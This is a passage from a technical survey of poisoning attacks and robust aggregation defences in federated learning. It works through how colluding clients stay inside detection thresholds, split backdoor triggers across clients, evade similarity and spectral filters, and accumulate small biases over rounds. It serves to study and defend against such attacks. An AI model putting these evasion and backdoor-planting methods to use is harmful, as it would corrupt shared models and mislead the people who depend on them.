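Suppose again that honest values scatter independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. An honest update lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the honest mean. If a colluder adds $z\sigma$ to every parameter of that mean, the resulting update lies $z\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from it. At $z = 1$ the two distances are about the same, so a server that compares them finds nothing unusual.

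Comparing distances between updates doesn't help either. By the estimate for Krum in the previous section, a colluder on its own can pass for honest up to $z = 1$, and 12 colluders sending identical updates among 51 clients can pass up to $z = 1.36$. On MNIST, Krum selected the malicious parameters even at $z = 1.5$, presumably because real updates scatter less evenly than the estimate assumes.

Honest deviations point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so the sum of $h$ of them has a length of only about $\sqrt{h}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The colluders all submit the same deviation, so the sum of $m$ of them has length $mz\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In units of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, 41 honest clients contribute about 6.4 and ten colluders at $z = 1$ contribute 10. The imbalance grows with the number of clients. With a hundred times as many, 4,100 honest clients contribute about 64 and 1,000 colluders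 contribute 1,000. The colluders can also repeat the same direction in the next round, while the honest deviations change.

Later attacks optimise the size or direction of the shift. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) describes a 2020 attack by Fang and colleagues that points malicious updates against the honest gradient and tunes their length to the aggregation rule in use. The Min-Max attack (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) does not depend on knowing the rule. It moves the malicious update as far as possible in a chosen direction while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the simple model above, the squared distance is about $(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$ between the malicious update and an honest one, and about $2d\sigma^2$ between two honest ones, so Min-Max would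 give $z \approx 1$, the value that Baruch and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

### Searching for the direction

The alignment that makes the attack effective also exposes it when every update is measured along the direction in which the colluders moved. Honest updates scatter along that direction with standard deviation $\sigma$, as they do along any other. The colluders lie $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the honest mean, which is 1,000 standard deviations in a model with a million parameters.

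The server doesn't have the direction in advance, but it can compute the one along which the updates vary most. This is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue. If that variance exceeds a threshold, defences called spectral filters remove or down-weight the updates furthest out along the direction. They then recompute the direction, because colluders may have spread their updates over several, and repeat until the variance along every direction is within the threshold. Choudhary and colleagues describe three such methods, called Filtering, No-Regret and SoS, which differ mainly in how they reduce the weights.

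A short calculation shows why this limits the damage. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the updates be malicious, all at a distance $D$ from the honest mean in one direction. They shift the average by $b = \varepsilon D$ and add a variance of $V = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ along that direction. Eliminating $D$ gives

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

Limiting the variance therefore limits the shift, and this limit does not depend on $d$. The threshold must be well above the honest variance, or the filter will remove many honest clients. Choudhary and colleagues cite thresholds between $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ and 9 times the honest variance. With the lower threshold and a fifth of the clients corrupt, the colluders can shift the average by at most about $0.96\,\sigma$ in total. Under plain averaging, the same colluders could move the model by $200\,\sigma$ by shifting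 their updates one standard deviation in each of a million parameters.

A spectral filter keeps the total error to order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$, which matches the general limit on any rule. Rules that treat each parameter separately can't match this, because they may allow an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$ in every coordinate, and across $d$ coordinates these errors combine to $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\,\sigma$.

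### HIDRA and filters that work in chunks

The covariance matrix of a model with $d$ parameters has $d^2$ entries, and standard methods need about $d^3$ steps to find its leading eigenvector. Choudhary and colleagues put this at roughly 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic scaling, a million parameters would take nearly five years. Practical implementations therefore cut each update into chunks of, say, 1,000 parameters, filter every chunk separately and join the results.

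Their attack, HIDRA, exploits the cutting. Within each chunk, it places all malicious updates at one point opposite the direction of the honest mean, just close enough for the variance to stay below the threshold. The filter finds no direction to correct, and all the malicious updates count in the average. Each chunk then carries an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$. The chunks cover different parameters, so the squared errors add up, and $c$ chunks give a total of order

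$$\sqrt{\varepsilon c}\;\sigma .$$

With a fixed chunk size, $c$ is proportional to $d$, so the error again grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$. The CIFAR-10 network in these experiments has 1.7 million parameters, and splitting them into 1,700 chunks multiplies the error of a single filter by 41. As the number of parameters grew, the measured error matched the predicted error almost exactly.

The experiments had 100 clients with identically distributed data, 20 of them malicious. HIDRA lowered accuracy under chunked Filtering from 94 to 7 per cent on MNIST, by 70 points on Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images), and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points in the same setting, because the filter removed their updates. When the attacker knew only its own clients' updates, HIDRA still lowered accuracy by 86 points on MNIST and 65 on Fashion-MNIST, but by only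 26 on CIFAR-10.

HIDRA requires the attacker to know the threshold, and it was not designed to be stealthy. The HIDRA paper notes that a defence built specifically for it could recognise its signature. HIDRA stays inside the honest spread only in the sense that it stays below the filter's variance limit. In the calculation above, each colluder is about 4.8 standard deviations of the honest updates from the mean along one direction in every chunk.

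Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental. They prove that, for a certain class of inputs, a fast filter of this strength could also be used to find the direction of greatest variance quickly, and they know of no general method that is fast enough to do that. The argument has less force for a round with few clients. A hundred updates can vary in at most 99 independent directions, however many parameters the model has, and a server can find the leading one from the 100 × 100 table of inner products between updates. This takes on the order of $n^2 d$ steps, which is also the figure they give for approximate methods. For 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, that is 17 billion steps instead of about $5 \times 10^{18}$. Chunking therefore looks avoidable in rounds of this size.

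### A filter without chunks

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), two of whom helped design HIDRA, offer a different way to avoid chunks in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. Their filter, RandEigen, first compresses each update by a random projection, in which every number in the compressed version is a randomly weighted sum of all the parameters. This roughly preserves distances between updates. With the settings they used, an image classifier's 262,000 parameters become about 1,250 numbers, and the 134 million parameters of the language model BERT become about 1,900. The compressed update approximately retains the full length of a shift that runs through the whole model, whereas a chunk of 1,000 parameters contains only a small piece of it.

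RandEigen then finds the direction of greatest variance among the compressed updates. It removes the update furthest from the mean along that direction, and removes each of the others with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean. It repeats this until the largest variance stops changing. The server needs neither a threshold nor clean data to compute one, so the attacker has no fixed limit to stay just below. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen where colluding clients watermark the shared model, calls RandEigen's stopping rule a heuristic.

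Lee and colleagues tested it against HIDRA with a fifth of the clients malicious:

| Task | RandEigen | Chunked Filtering | Chunked No-Regret | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment analysis with BERT | 92.7% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 44.8% |

On MNIST, RandEigen took about 2 seconds per training step, while chunked Filtering took 37. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Both RandEigen and the chunked filters withstood the attack that Fang and colleagues designed against the trimmed mean. Results were similar until about a third of the clients were malicious.

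The theory is weaker than these results. The proof covers only $\varepsilon$ up to 1/12, and it bounds the expected error by

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon} + 2\right)$$

times the honest standard deviation in the direction where honest updates vary most. At $\varepsilon = 1/12$ this is 116. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 903, so the guarantee gets worse as the colluders become fewer. Lee and colleagues call the error near-optimal because it does not grow with the number of parameters, which is true for a fixed $\varepsilon$. For the image classifier, though, 116 is hardly better than $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, which is 148. One safeguard also lapses in the main experiments. RandEigen is supposed to stop when fewer than $(1-5\varepsilon)n$ updates remain, and at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ that number is zero.

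Lee and colleagues did not include the attack by Baruch and colleagues in their federated tests. RandEigen should probably catch it, since identical shifts across a million parameters create a very large variance in one direction. This assumes that honest values vary independently in each parameter. If honest updates already vary strongly along a few directions, colluders could shift their updates along one of those and stand out much less. HIDRA was designed to stay below the fixed threshold of older filters, so RandEigen's success against it does not show how well RandEigen would handle an attack designed around RandEigen's stopping rule. Lee and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could reach its goal through biases too small to detect in any single step.

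## Copies, complementary pieces and tests for resemblance

In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, every colluder sends the same vector. Identical updates are easy to coordinate, and if the server leaves some colluders out of a round, the others still push the model in the same direction. But the similarity of these updates can expose the colluders, even when each update is within the normal range of honest ones. Colluders can avoid this by sending different updates that do harm only when combined. In a backdoor attack, for example, each colluder can train on one part of the trigger.

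### Comparing the directions of updates

The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on the updates' lengths, so colluders can't make their copies look less similar by scaling them to different sizes.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Colluders A and B send the updates (3, 4) and (4, 3), and an honest client C sends (4, −3). All three updates have length 5. The cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for A and B, (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 for B and C, and 0 for A and C.

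FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, uses this measure to weaken groups of clients under one attacker's control. According to Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, the server adds up each client's past updates, compares the sums in pairs, and gives a lower learning rate to clients whose sums are similar. If $H_i$ is the sum for client $i$, a simplified weight of this kind is

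$$w_i = 1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(H_i,H_j) .$$

If the three vectors above are such sums, A and B get a weight of 0.04 each and C gets 0.72. Adding up past updates helps because batch noise partly cancels over the rounds, while the colluders' shared goal keeps moving their sums in the same direction. The method doesn't require an estimate of how many clients are malicious, but even when nobody attacks, it lowers the weight of whichever clients happen to be most alike.

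Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, use a fixed threshold instead. For each client the server counts how many others sent an update with a similarity above 0.8 in the current round:

$$\text{score}_k=\#\{\,j\neq k:\ \cos(u_k,u_j)>0.8\,\} .$$

It rejects every client with a score above zero. In the example, A and B score 1, so the server drops both and keeps C.

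Outlier tests rely on honest updates being close together, whereas FoolsGold expects malicious ones to be. Wan and colleagues argue that a server which simply combines the two approaches will reject honest clients in one situation or the other. To avoid this, their defence first removes near-identical updates, using a similarity threshold of 0.8, and then looks for outliers among the rest with a spectral filter. They consider 0.8 safe because they believe honest updates are never that similar, even when all clients draw their data from one distribution.

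A small calculation shows when that holds. Suppose every honest update is the sum of a common vector of length $L$ and a random part of length $s$, and the random parts of different clients are unrelated. Two honest updates then have a similarity of about

$$\frac{L^2}{L^2+s^2} ,$$

which exceeds 0.8 once $L$ is more than twice $s$. Krum's guarantee for one malicious client in seven needs $L$ to be at least 4.2 times $s$. At that ratio the similarity of honest clients is 0.95, and the colluding score would reject all of them. So in this model the score is usable only where Krum has no guarantee.

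Rejecting both members of a similar pair also lets an attacker remove honest clients. An attacker who can see honest updates, as Wan and colleagues allow, can have each colluder copy a different honest client. The server then discards the colluders along with the clients they copied. Nothing malicious enters the model, but it loses the honest clients' updates, which matters if those clients hold rare data.

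### Colluders as a group in a graph

Pairwise scores consider one pair at a time. FedCut, from Gu and colleagues, considers the whole pattern of similarities. It treats the clients as nodes of a graph and gives the link between clients $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$A_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u_i-u_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right) ,$$

where $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With $h^2=10$, the link between A and B in the example has a weight of 0.90, the link between B and C 0.17, and the link between A and C 0.08. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure depends on length. If B doubled its update to (8, 6), its similarity to A would stay at 0.96, but the weight of their link would fall to 0.23.

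FedCut then divides the clients into groups $B_1,\dots,B_c$ that have strong links inside and weak links between them. It minimises the normalised cut, a quantity from image segmentation:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\frac{W^t(B_i,\overline{B_i})}{\mathrm{Vol}^t(B_i)} .$$

The numerator measures the links leaving group $B_i$ in round $t$, and the denominator measures all the links of its members. Dividing by the denominator makes the method less likely to split off single clients just because they have few links. Summing over $t$ favours groups whose members stay linked over many rounds. The server keeps the largest group and discards the others.

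The server doesn't know in advance how many groups there are, so it infers the number from the eigenvalues of the link matrix, rescaled so that the largest is 1. If the groups had no links between them, each would contribute one eigenvalue of exactly 1. With weak links these eigenvalues stay close to 1, and the server counts those that come before the largest drop in the sorted list. FedCut also chooses $h$ to make this drop as large as possible.

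Gu and colleagues illustrate this with 70 honest clients and 30 attackers:

| What the attackers send | Number of groups | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated random noise | 31 | 70 honest clients together, 30 single attackers |
| One shared vector far from the honest updates | 2 | 70 honest clients, 30 attackers |
| Copies of one honest client's update | 70 | 30 attackers with the client they copied, 69 single honest clients |

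In the last case, the copies are so close together that the honest clients look unconnected by comparison. FedCut therefore treats a group count above half the number of clients as a sign of mimicry and cuts the links of every client in a group of two or more, including the honest client whose update the attackers copied.

The 2022 experiments tested FedCut and other defences against untargeted attacks, with 30 of 100 clients malicious. On CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data, the attack by Baruch and colleagues reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, under the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. Accuracy under FedCut was 68.4 per cent. When the colluders formed four separate groups, accuracy was 10.5 per cent under a defence that sorted clients into two clusters and 67.0 per cent under FedCut.

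FedCut's convergence proof covers less than these experiments because it assumes that colluders lie much farther from the honest mean than any honest client does. For colluders inside the honest range, FedCut relies on the mimicry rule, which works only if they are nearly identical. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single attacker inside that range can count as honest. But several attackers could each stay inside the range, differ from each other and still work towards the same result.

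### A trigger in four parts

Xie and colleagues' distributed backdoor attack (DBA) gives each colluding client a different part of the trigger. On MNIST, the whole trigger was four short white bars near the top left corner of the image. Each of four clients added one bar to some of its training images and labelled those images as the digit 2. No client trained on an image with all four bars, but the attacker aimed to make the shared model read any digit with all four as a 2.

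The parts work together because a network adds up evidence. Suppose the score for the correct digit is 6 points higher than the score for a 2, and each bar adds 2 points to the score for a 2. With one bar, the correct digit still leads by 4 points, but with all four, the 2 leads by 2. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in their model, which classified a handwritten 4 as a 4 when it had any one of the bars and as a 2 when it had all four. In the experiments where the attackers took part in every round, the whole trigger worked more often than any of its parts.

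They tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and LOAN, a set of consumer loan records. Each image data set had 100 clients with differing data, ten of which took part in each round. For LOAN, the clients were US states, and three attackers manipulated two features each. They compared the attack with one in which a single attacker trained on the undivided trigger, with about the same total number of altered pixels.

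In the repeated attack, the attackers took part in every round. On MNIST under FoolsGold, the split trigger succeeded 91.55 per cent of the time by round 30, compared with 2.91 per cent for the undivided trigger. On Tiny ImageNet under the geometric median, the split trigger succeeded, while the undivided one failed for at least 80 rounds. In the one-off attack, each attacker sent a single scaled-up update, and the server used plain averaging. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger on MNIST still worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the undivided one.

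Xie and colleagues also measured how the two defences treated the attackers in the repeated attack:

| Data | Distance from geometric median, each part | Distance, undivided | FoolsGold weight, parts together | Weight, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAN | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 1.03 to 1.48 | 2.57 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 148 to 175 | 196 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43 to 397 | 431 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

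The parts were closer to the geometric median on every data set, so the rule gave them more weight. On LOAN, the difference was much smaller than the variation between rounds.

### Four attackers against one

The FoolsGold column affects how the 91.55 and 2.91 per cent should be interpreted. The lone attacker on MNIST had no second client with the same trigger to resemble, and FoolsGold gave it full weight, 1.00. The four attackers that each had part of the trigger received a combined weight of 3.98 in a round of ten clients. The experiment therefore compared four attackers at almost full weight with one at full weight, so it cannot show whether four clients with different parts do better than four with the same trigger.

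FoolsGold did detect a resemblance between the parts on the harder image sets. On CIFAR-10, it gave three of the four attackers weights between 0.26 and 0.37. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the attackers' shared target label.

They also ran a fairer version of the one-off attack, in which the lone attacker attacked as many times as the trigger had parts, with correspondingly fewer poisoned examples each time. The split trigger did better on LOAN and MNIST, and the undivided one did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. When they instead reduced the amount of data used in each attack, the split trigger lasted longer on all three image sets. They object that letting one client attack several times favours the lone attacker.

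Other conditions also helped the split trigger. In the repeated attack, all four attackers took part in every round, so 40 per cent of the updates were malicious. If a server picks ten of 100 clients at random, it will pick the same four clients together in only about one round in 19,000. The attackers also waited until the model had nearly converged, because poisoning from the start kept its accuracy on ordinary inputs low. The parts of the trigger also had to be close together. The attack did badly with one part in each corner of the image, possibly because each of the network's filters covers only a small area.

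In the one-off attack, the parts had to arrive in different rounds, which on MNIST were rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. When all the attackers sent their scaled updates in the same round, the attack performed poorly on every data set and ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, because the combined update was too large. The server averaged ten updates and used a learning rate of 0.1, so it multiplied each update by a hundredth. On the image sets, every attacker multiplied its update by 100, so each one moved the model by the full length of the original update. Four such updates in the same round moved the model about four times too far.

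A factor of 25 would have been enough for attackers who shared one round, so the failure came from scaling each part as if its sender were alone. The one-off version of DBA divides the trigger but not the size of the update, so a server that checks length would receive four large updates instead of one. For that reason, Xie and colleagues tested the defences only against the repeated attack, which does not depend on scaling.

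Against Multi-Krum, which averages the updates with the best Krum scores, the split trigger worked better than the undivided one on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Neither worked well on LOAN or MNIST. Against Bulyan, the split trigger had some success, but only on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues suggest that honest clients agree quickly on simple tasks, so their updates vary less and poisoned updates are easier to distinguish.

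### Tuning the trigger as well as the update

*Poisoning with Cerberus* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2023) compared several colluders using one shared trigger with several colluders using a split one, which Xie and colleagues had not done. It also proposed an attack, Cerberus, in which the colluders adjust the trigger, the size of their updates and their resemblance to each other.

Each colluder in Cerberus trains on clean and poisoned examples while minimising two extra terms,

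$$\alpha\sum_i \|h_i-h_i^{\,0}\| \;+\; \beta\sum_{i,j}\cos(h_i,h_j) .$$

Here $h_i$ is the colluder's local model and $h_i^{\,0}$ is the model the same client would have trained without poisoned data. The first term keeps the colluder close to honest behaviour, and the second discourages resemblance. The colluders also alter the trigger, within a fixed distance of its original form, to make it easier to learn. This attack takes more coordination than DBA because the colluders have to exchange their poisoned models during the round.

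Adjusting the trigger helps because some triggers require a smaller change to the model than others. Let $\epsilon$ be the distance between an image with the trigger and an image that an unpoisoned model would already put in the target class. Lyu and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds on the change that the backdoor causes in each layer, and the leading term of both is proportional to $\epsilon$. A trigger with a small $\epsilon$ therefore needs little poisoning, and if $\epsilon$ is zero, it needs none because it already fools the unpoisoned model.

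In the experiments, the server chose 20 clients per round, and at most four of them were malicious. Clients held differing data. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that the model put in the target class:

| Data and defence | Same trigger | Split trigger | Cerberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, FoolsGold | 72.7 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Krum | 89.0 | 0.1 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Multi-Krum | 88.1 | 88.2 | 99.3 |
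| CIFAR-100, geometric median | 73.4 | 11.6 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100, spectral filter (DnC) | 92.4 | 73.4 | 97.2 |
| LOAN, FoolsGold | 0 | 0.9 | 100.0 |
| LOAN, Krum | 0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| LOAN, geometric median | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), splitting the trigger was usually a disadvantage. The shared and split triggers were about equally strong under a defence that only adds noise to local models, at 73.0 and 73.5 per cent respectively. FoolsGold stopped the split trigger but let most of the shared one through, the reverse of what Xie and colleagues had reported on MNIST.

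Lyu and colleagues blame the manual division of the trigger, which they think introduces artefacts that push the poisoned updates further from the honest ones. Timing may also have contributed. Lyu and colleagues began the attack on CIFAR-100 in round 10, whereas Xie and colleagues waited until round 200 on CIFAR-10 because early poisoning worked badly.

When colluders use the same trigger on different local data, their updates differ, much as honest clients' updates do. A test for copied updates may therefore miss them, which makes the shared trigger's success under FoolsGold less surprising.

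Cerberus matched or beat both alternatives against all 13 defences on CIFAR-100 and LOAN. Most of this advantage did not come from making the colluders differ. When Lyu and colleagues removed the penalty on resemblance, the attack's success rate against FoolsGold on LOAN fell from 99.97 to 99.96 per cent. The rate fell to 0 against FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median when they kept the penalty but stopped adjusting the trigger.

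The penalty may have had little effect because its formula compares whole local models, which resemble each other anyway since they all start from the same global model. If the global model has length 10 and two clients add perpendicular updates of length 1, the updates have a similarity of 0 but the models have a similarity of 0.99. FoolsGold compares updates, so the ablation provides little evidence about what would happen if colluders made their updates differ.

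### Backdoors that interfere with each other

The parts of a split trigger all lead to the same target class, so training on one part tends to support the others. This changes when the attackers have different goals. *Act in Collusion* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies several attackers who each plant a backdoor with its own trigger and target class, at different times.

They found that backdoors can conflict in two ways. If two triggers look alike, the same parameters have to produce different outputs for similar patterns, and at least one backdoor becomes less effective. A new backdoor also weakens earlier ones, because its training examples produce gradients that partly cancel the earlier malicious updates. The success of earlier backdoors dropped almost to zero in the rounds when a new attacker began. Colluders who don't coordinate their goals can therefore undo each other's work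 even if the server does nothing to stop them.

Liu and colleagues reduce the conflict by making the triggers very different and by using what they call replay, in which each attacker's training data includes a few examples of the other attackers' backdoors. In their abstract, they report success rates above 93 per cent for three backdoors 30 rounds after the attack, but their introduction gives above 83 per cent.

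Replay probably makes the attackers easier to recognise as a group. Three clients that would each have trained on a different backdoor now train on all three, so their updates should become more alike. Liu and colleagues tested their attack against two defences that act during aggregation, but not against FoolsGold, which they class among the methods that examine updates before aggregation. They also scaled up the malicious updates, which exposes them to limits on update length, as in the one-off version of DBA. An earlier successor to DBA, which they call FCBA, assigns combinations of trigger parts to make a single backdoor last longer.

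### Close to the others, but not too close

The defences so far look for colluders who are too far from the honest clients or too close to each other. ProDiGy, from Ergisi and colleagues, puts both demands into one score. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the squared distance from client $k$'s update to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k$ contain client $k$ and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours. The score is the product of

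$$p_k=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{n-f-1}\delta_{k,i}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_k=\frac{\text{standard deviation of } N_k}{\text{length of the mean of } N_k} .$$

The first factor is higher for clients closer to the bulk of the others, leaving out the $f$ farthest and the $f-1$ nearest. The second is higher when a client's immediate neighbourhood is more varied. If $f$ colluders send the same vector, each has only copies in its neighbourhood, so the standard deviation there is zero and so is the colluder's score. The server discards the $f$ clients with the lowest scores and averages the rest, weighted by score.

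In 2025 Ergisi and colleagues tested this with ten clients, three of them malicious, holding very different CIFAR-10 data. In one typical setting, the attack by Baruch and colleagues, scaled to do the most damage, reduced five other defences to between 10 and 24 per cent accuracy. ProDiGy kept 66 per cent, compared with 75 without an attack. On a handwriting data set with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, it kept 87.5 per cent, while no other defence exceeded 22.4. The other defences all used the nearest-neighbour averaging that Allouah and colleagues recommend.

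ProDiGy did worst against a much simpler attack, sign flipping, in which each malicious client computes its honest update and sends the negative. With ten clients whose data differed greatly, this reduced ProDiGy to 47 per cent, while plain averaging kept 64 per cent. The malicious clients need no coordination, and their updates differ from each other exactly as much as their honest ones would have. In one such round, Ergisi and colleagues found that some malicious updates were closer to an honest client's update than another honest client's update was.

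The earlier model of honest updates shows how far colluders can satisfy both demands. In this example, the common vector and each client's random part have the same length $s$, and ten of the 100 clients collude. The scores below are scaled so that an honest client scores 1.

| What the colluders send | Closeness | Variety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, shifted sideways by s/2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
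| The same shift, each with its own random part | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A random part only | 0.67 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| A random part and the common vector, reversed and cut to 0.4 of its length | 0.51 | 2.1 | 1.04 |
| Their honest updates with the sign flipped | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

"Sideways" means at right angles to the common vector, a direction a backdoor might need. Colluders who shift that way score lower than honest clients even if they vary their updates, so in this idealised model the server would remove all ten. Real honest scores vary, and some are likely to fall below 0.80 when clients hold different data. The server would then discard honest clients instead of colluders.

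Colluders who pull against the common vector get a higher variety score, because the score divides by the length of the neighbourhood's mean, which shrinks when their updates cancel each other. Clients who send pure noise score more than twice as high as honest clients. They can also push backwards a little and still match the honest clients' score. This would slow training but could not steer the model somewhere new.

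The weakness against sign flipping also follows from the model. The product is 0.33 when the common vector is as long as the random part. If clients disagree more and the common vector is only a quarter as long, the product rises to 0.89, and flipped updates become hard to tell from honest ones.

ProDiGy has no proof of robustness, and it works best when given the accurate number of malicious clients. Ergisi and colleagues leave the question of how colluders could best attack it to future research. The formula leaves a gap if the colluders form two groups of copies instead of one, because each neighbourhood then contains both groups and its standard deviation is no longer zero. The colluding score of Wan and colleagues would still catch them, because every colluder has an exact copy in its own group.

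Combining a test for copies with an outlier test does reduce what colluders can achieve, and the same model gives an idea of how much. By the earlier estimate, Krum lets 12 identical copies among 51 clients shift sideways by up to $1.36\,s$. Now let the server first reject every pair with a similarity above 0.8. The colluders have to add random parts of their own to get below the threshold, and these parts use up some of the distance that Krum tolerates. If $B$ is the common shift and $E$ the length of the added random part, both in units of $s$, the two tests require

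$$E^2>\frac{1+B^2}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 26\,B^2+48\,E^2<48 .$$

The largest shift that satisfies both is $0.97\,s$, 28 per cent less than before. A threshold of 0.6 would lower it to $0.53\,s$. But two honest updates in this model already have a similarity of 0.5, so a threshold that strict would soon reject honest clients who hold similar data.

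## Spreading the attack over rounds, and rules that remember earlier rounds

The limits on colluders in the earlier sections apply to a single round. With 20 colluders among 100 clients, even the best rule has a worst-case error of about a sixth of the honest clients' standard deviation. One error of that size does little harm, because each round changes the model only slightly. But training runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and colluders can push the model in the same direction in all of them. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a time-coupled attack.

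### How small biases add up

Suppose that, along one direction in which the model can move, every round's combined update contains a constant bias $b$ and an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $T$ rounds, the biases add up to $bT$, while the random errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. If $b = 0.1\sigma$, the bias is too small to detect in one round, but the accumulated bias is as large as the typical accumulated error after 100 rounds and ten times as large after 10,000.

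The attacker is usually in a better position than that. The noise in a single client's update hides a colluder's deviation, but the combined update has much less noise because it averages over many clients. Twenty colluders who each deviate by 1.5 shift the average of 100 clients by 0.3, while the noise of the eighty honest clients moves it by only about 0.09. The bias in the average is larger than the noise from the first round, although no colluder looks unusual. The server can't detect this bias because it has no correct average to compare against.

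Honest training pulls the model back. Suppose the loss along this direction is

$$f(x) = \frac{\mu}{2}\,(x-x^*)^2 ,$$

where $x^*$ is the best value and $\mu$ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. Honest clients push back with a force of $\mu(x-x^*)$, which grows as the model moves away. The model settles where this force equals the bias:

$$x-x^* = \frac{b}{\mu} , \qquad f(x)-f(x^*) = \frac{b^2}{2\mu} .$$

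With a curvature of 0.1, a bias of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first poisoned round moves the parameter by 0.03. The parameter eventually settles 3 away from the optimum, a hundred times the first step, and the excess loss there is 0.45. It takes 69 rounds to get halfway to that position.

Neither formula includes the learning rate. Lowering it late in training is a common way to reduce the effect of noise, but with a constant bias this only slows the drift the bias causes. A flatter loss leaves the model further from the optimum, with greater excess loss.

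Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested how much of an attack's effect comes from accumulation. They ran the attack by Baruch and colleagues against the trimmed mean. When the colluders reversed the sign of the shift every round but kept its size the same, training converged normally. The harm had therefore come from repeating the shift in the same direction over many rounds.

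In Baruch and colleagues' attack, the colluders push in nearly the same direction from round to round without having to plan it. They shift each parameter by a multiple of its standard deviation across honest clients, always with the same sign, and these standard deviations change slowly during training. Over 6,250 rounds, Özfatura and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between one round's shift and the next.

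### What a server without memory cannot tell apart

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that rules which ignore history cannot fully remove such a bias. For any rule of this kind, there is a training problem on which the expected excess loss after $t$ rounds is still at least of order

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu} ,$$

where $\delta$ is the colluding fraction and $\sigma^2$ now bounds the variance of a single honest client's gradient. More rounds do not help.

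The theorem assumes a smooth loss with curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere. It also assumes that honest clients compute independent gradients that are correct on average, so these gradients differ through sampling noise but not client drift. The colluders see everything the honest clients compute, and the same clients collude in every round. The number of colluders must satisfy $\delta n \ge 4(1+\log t)$, which means at least 41 for 10,000 rounds.

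The order of the bound follows from the earlier results. In one round, colluders can force an error of order $\sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma$ on any rule. If they force the same error in every round, then $b=\sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma$, and the formula $b^2/2\mu$ gives $\delta\sigma^2/2\mu$.

Memory would help because it connects the small biases that one client sends in different rounds. In the earlier example, ten of 100 updates were 3.16 and the rest were 0, and the server could not tell whether colluders had sent the ten. Suppose it now receives such a set in every round. If everyone is honest and each client draws an unusual batch one time in ten, different clients send the 3.16s each round, whereas if ten colluders send them, the same ten clients do so every time. The server can't distinguish these cases from the values alone, but it can within a few rounds if it keeps a record for each client, because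 the chance that a given honest client sends 3.16 ten times in a row is one in ten billion.

The colluders could take turns, with ten of the twenty sending 3.16 in any one round. Each would then send it in half the rounds instead of a tenth of them, and the server would need a longer record before the difference emerged.

The theorem applies to every rule, with or without memory, whose output stays the same when clients swap updates with one another within each round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median all have this property. So does a rule that uses the server's earlier combined updates but no record of who contributed what. RandEigen, the 2025 spectral filter, also processes each round's updates without regard to who sent them. The theorem doesn't cover FoolsGold and FedCut because they track individual clients over time.

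The theorem shows that no such rule can be guaranteed to reach the optimum under these assumptions. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular rule will lose on a particular data set.

### Averaging each client over time

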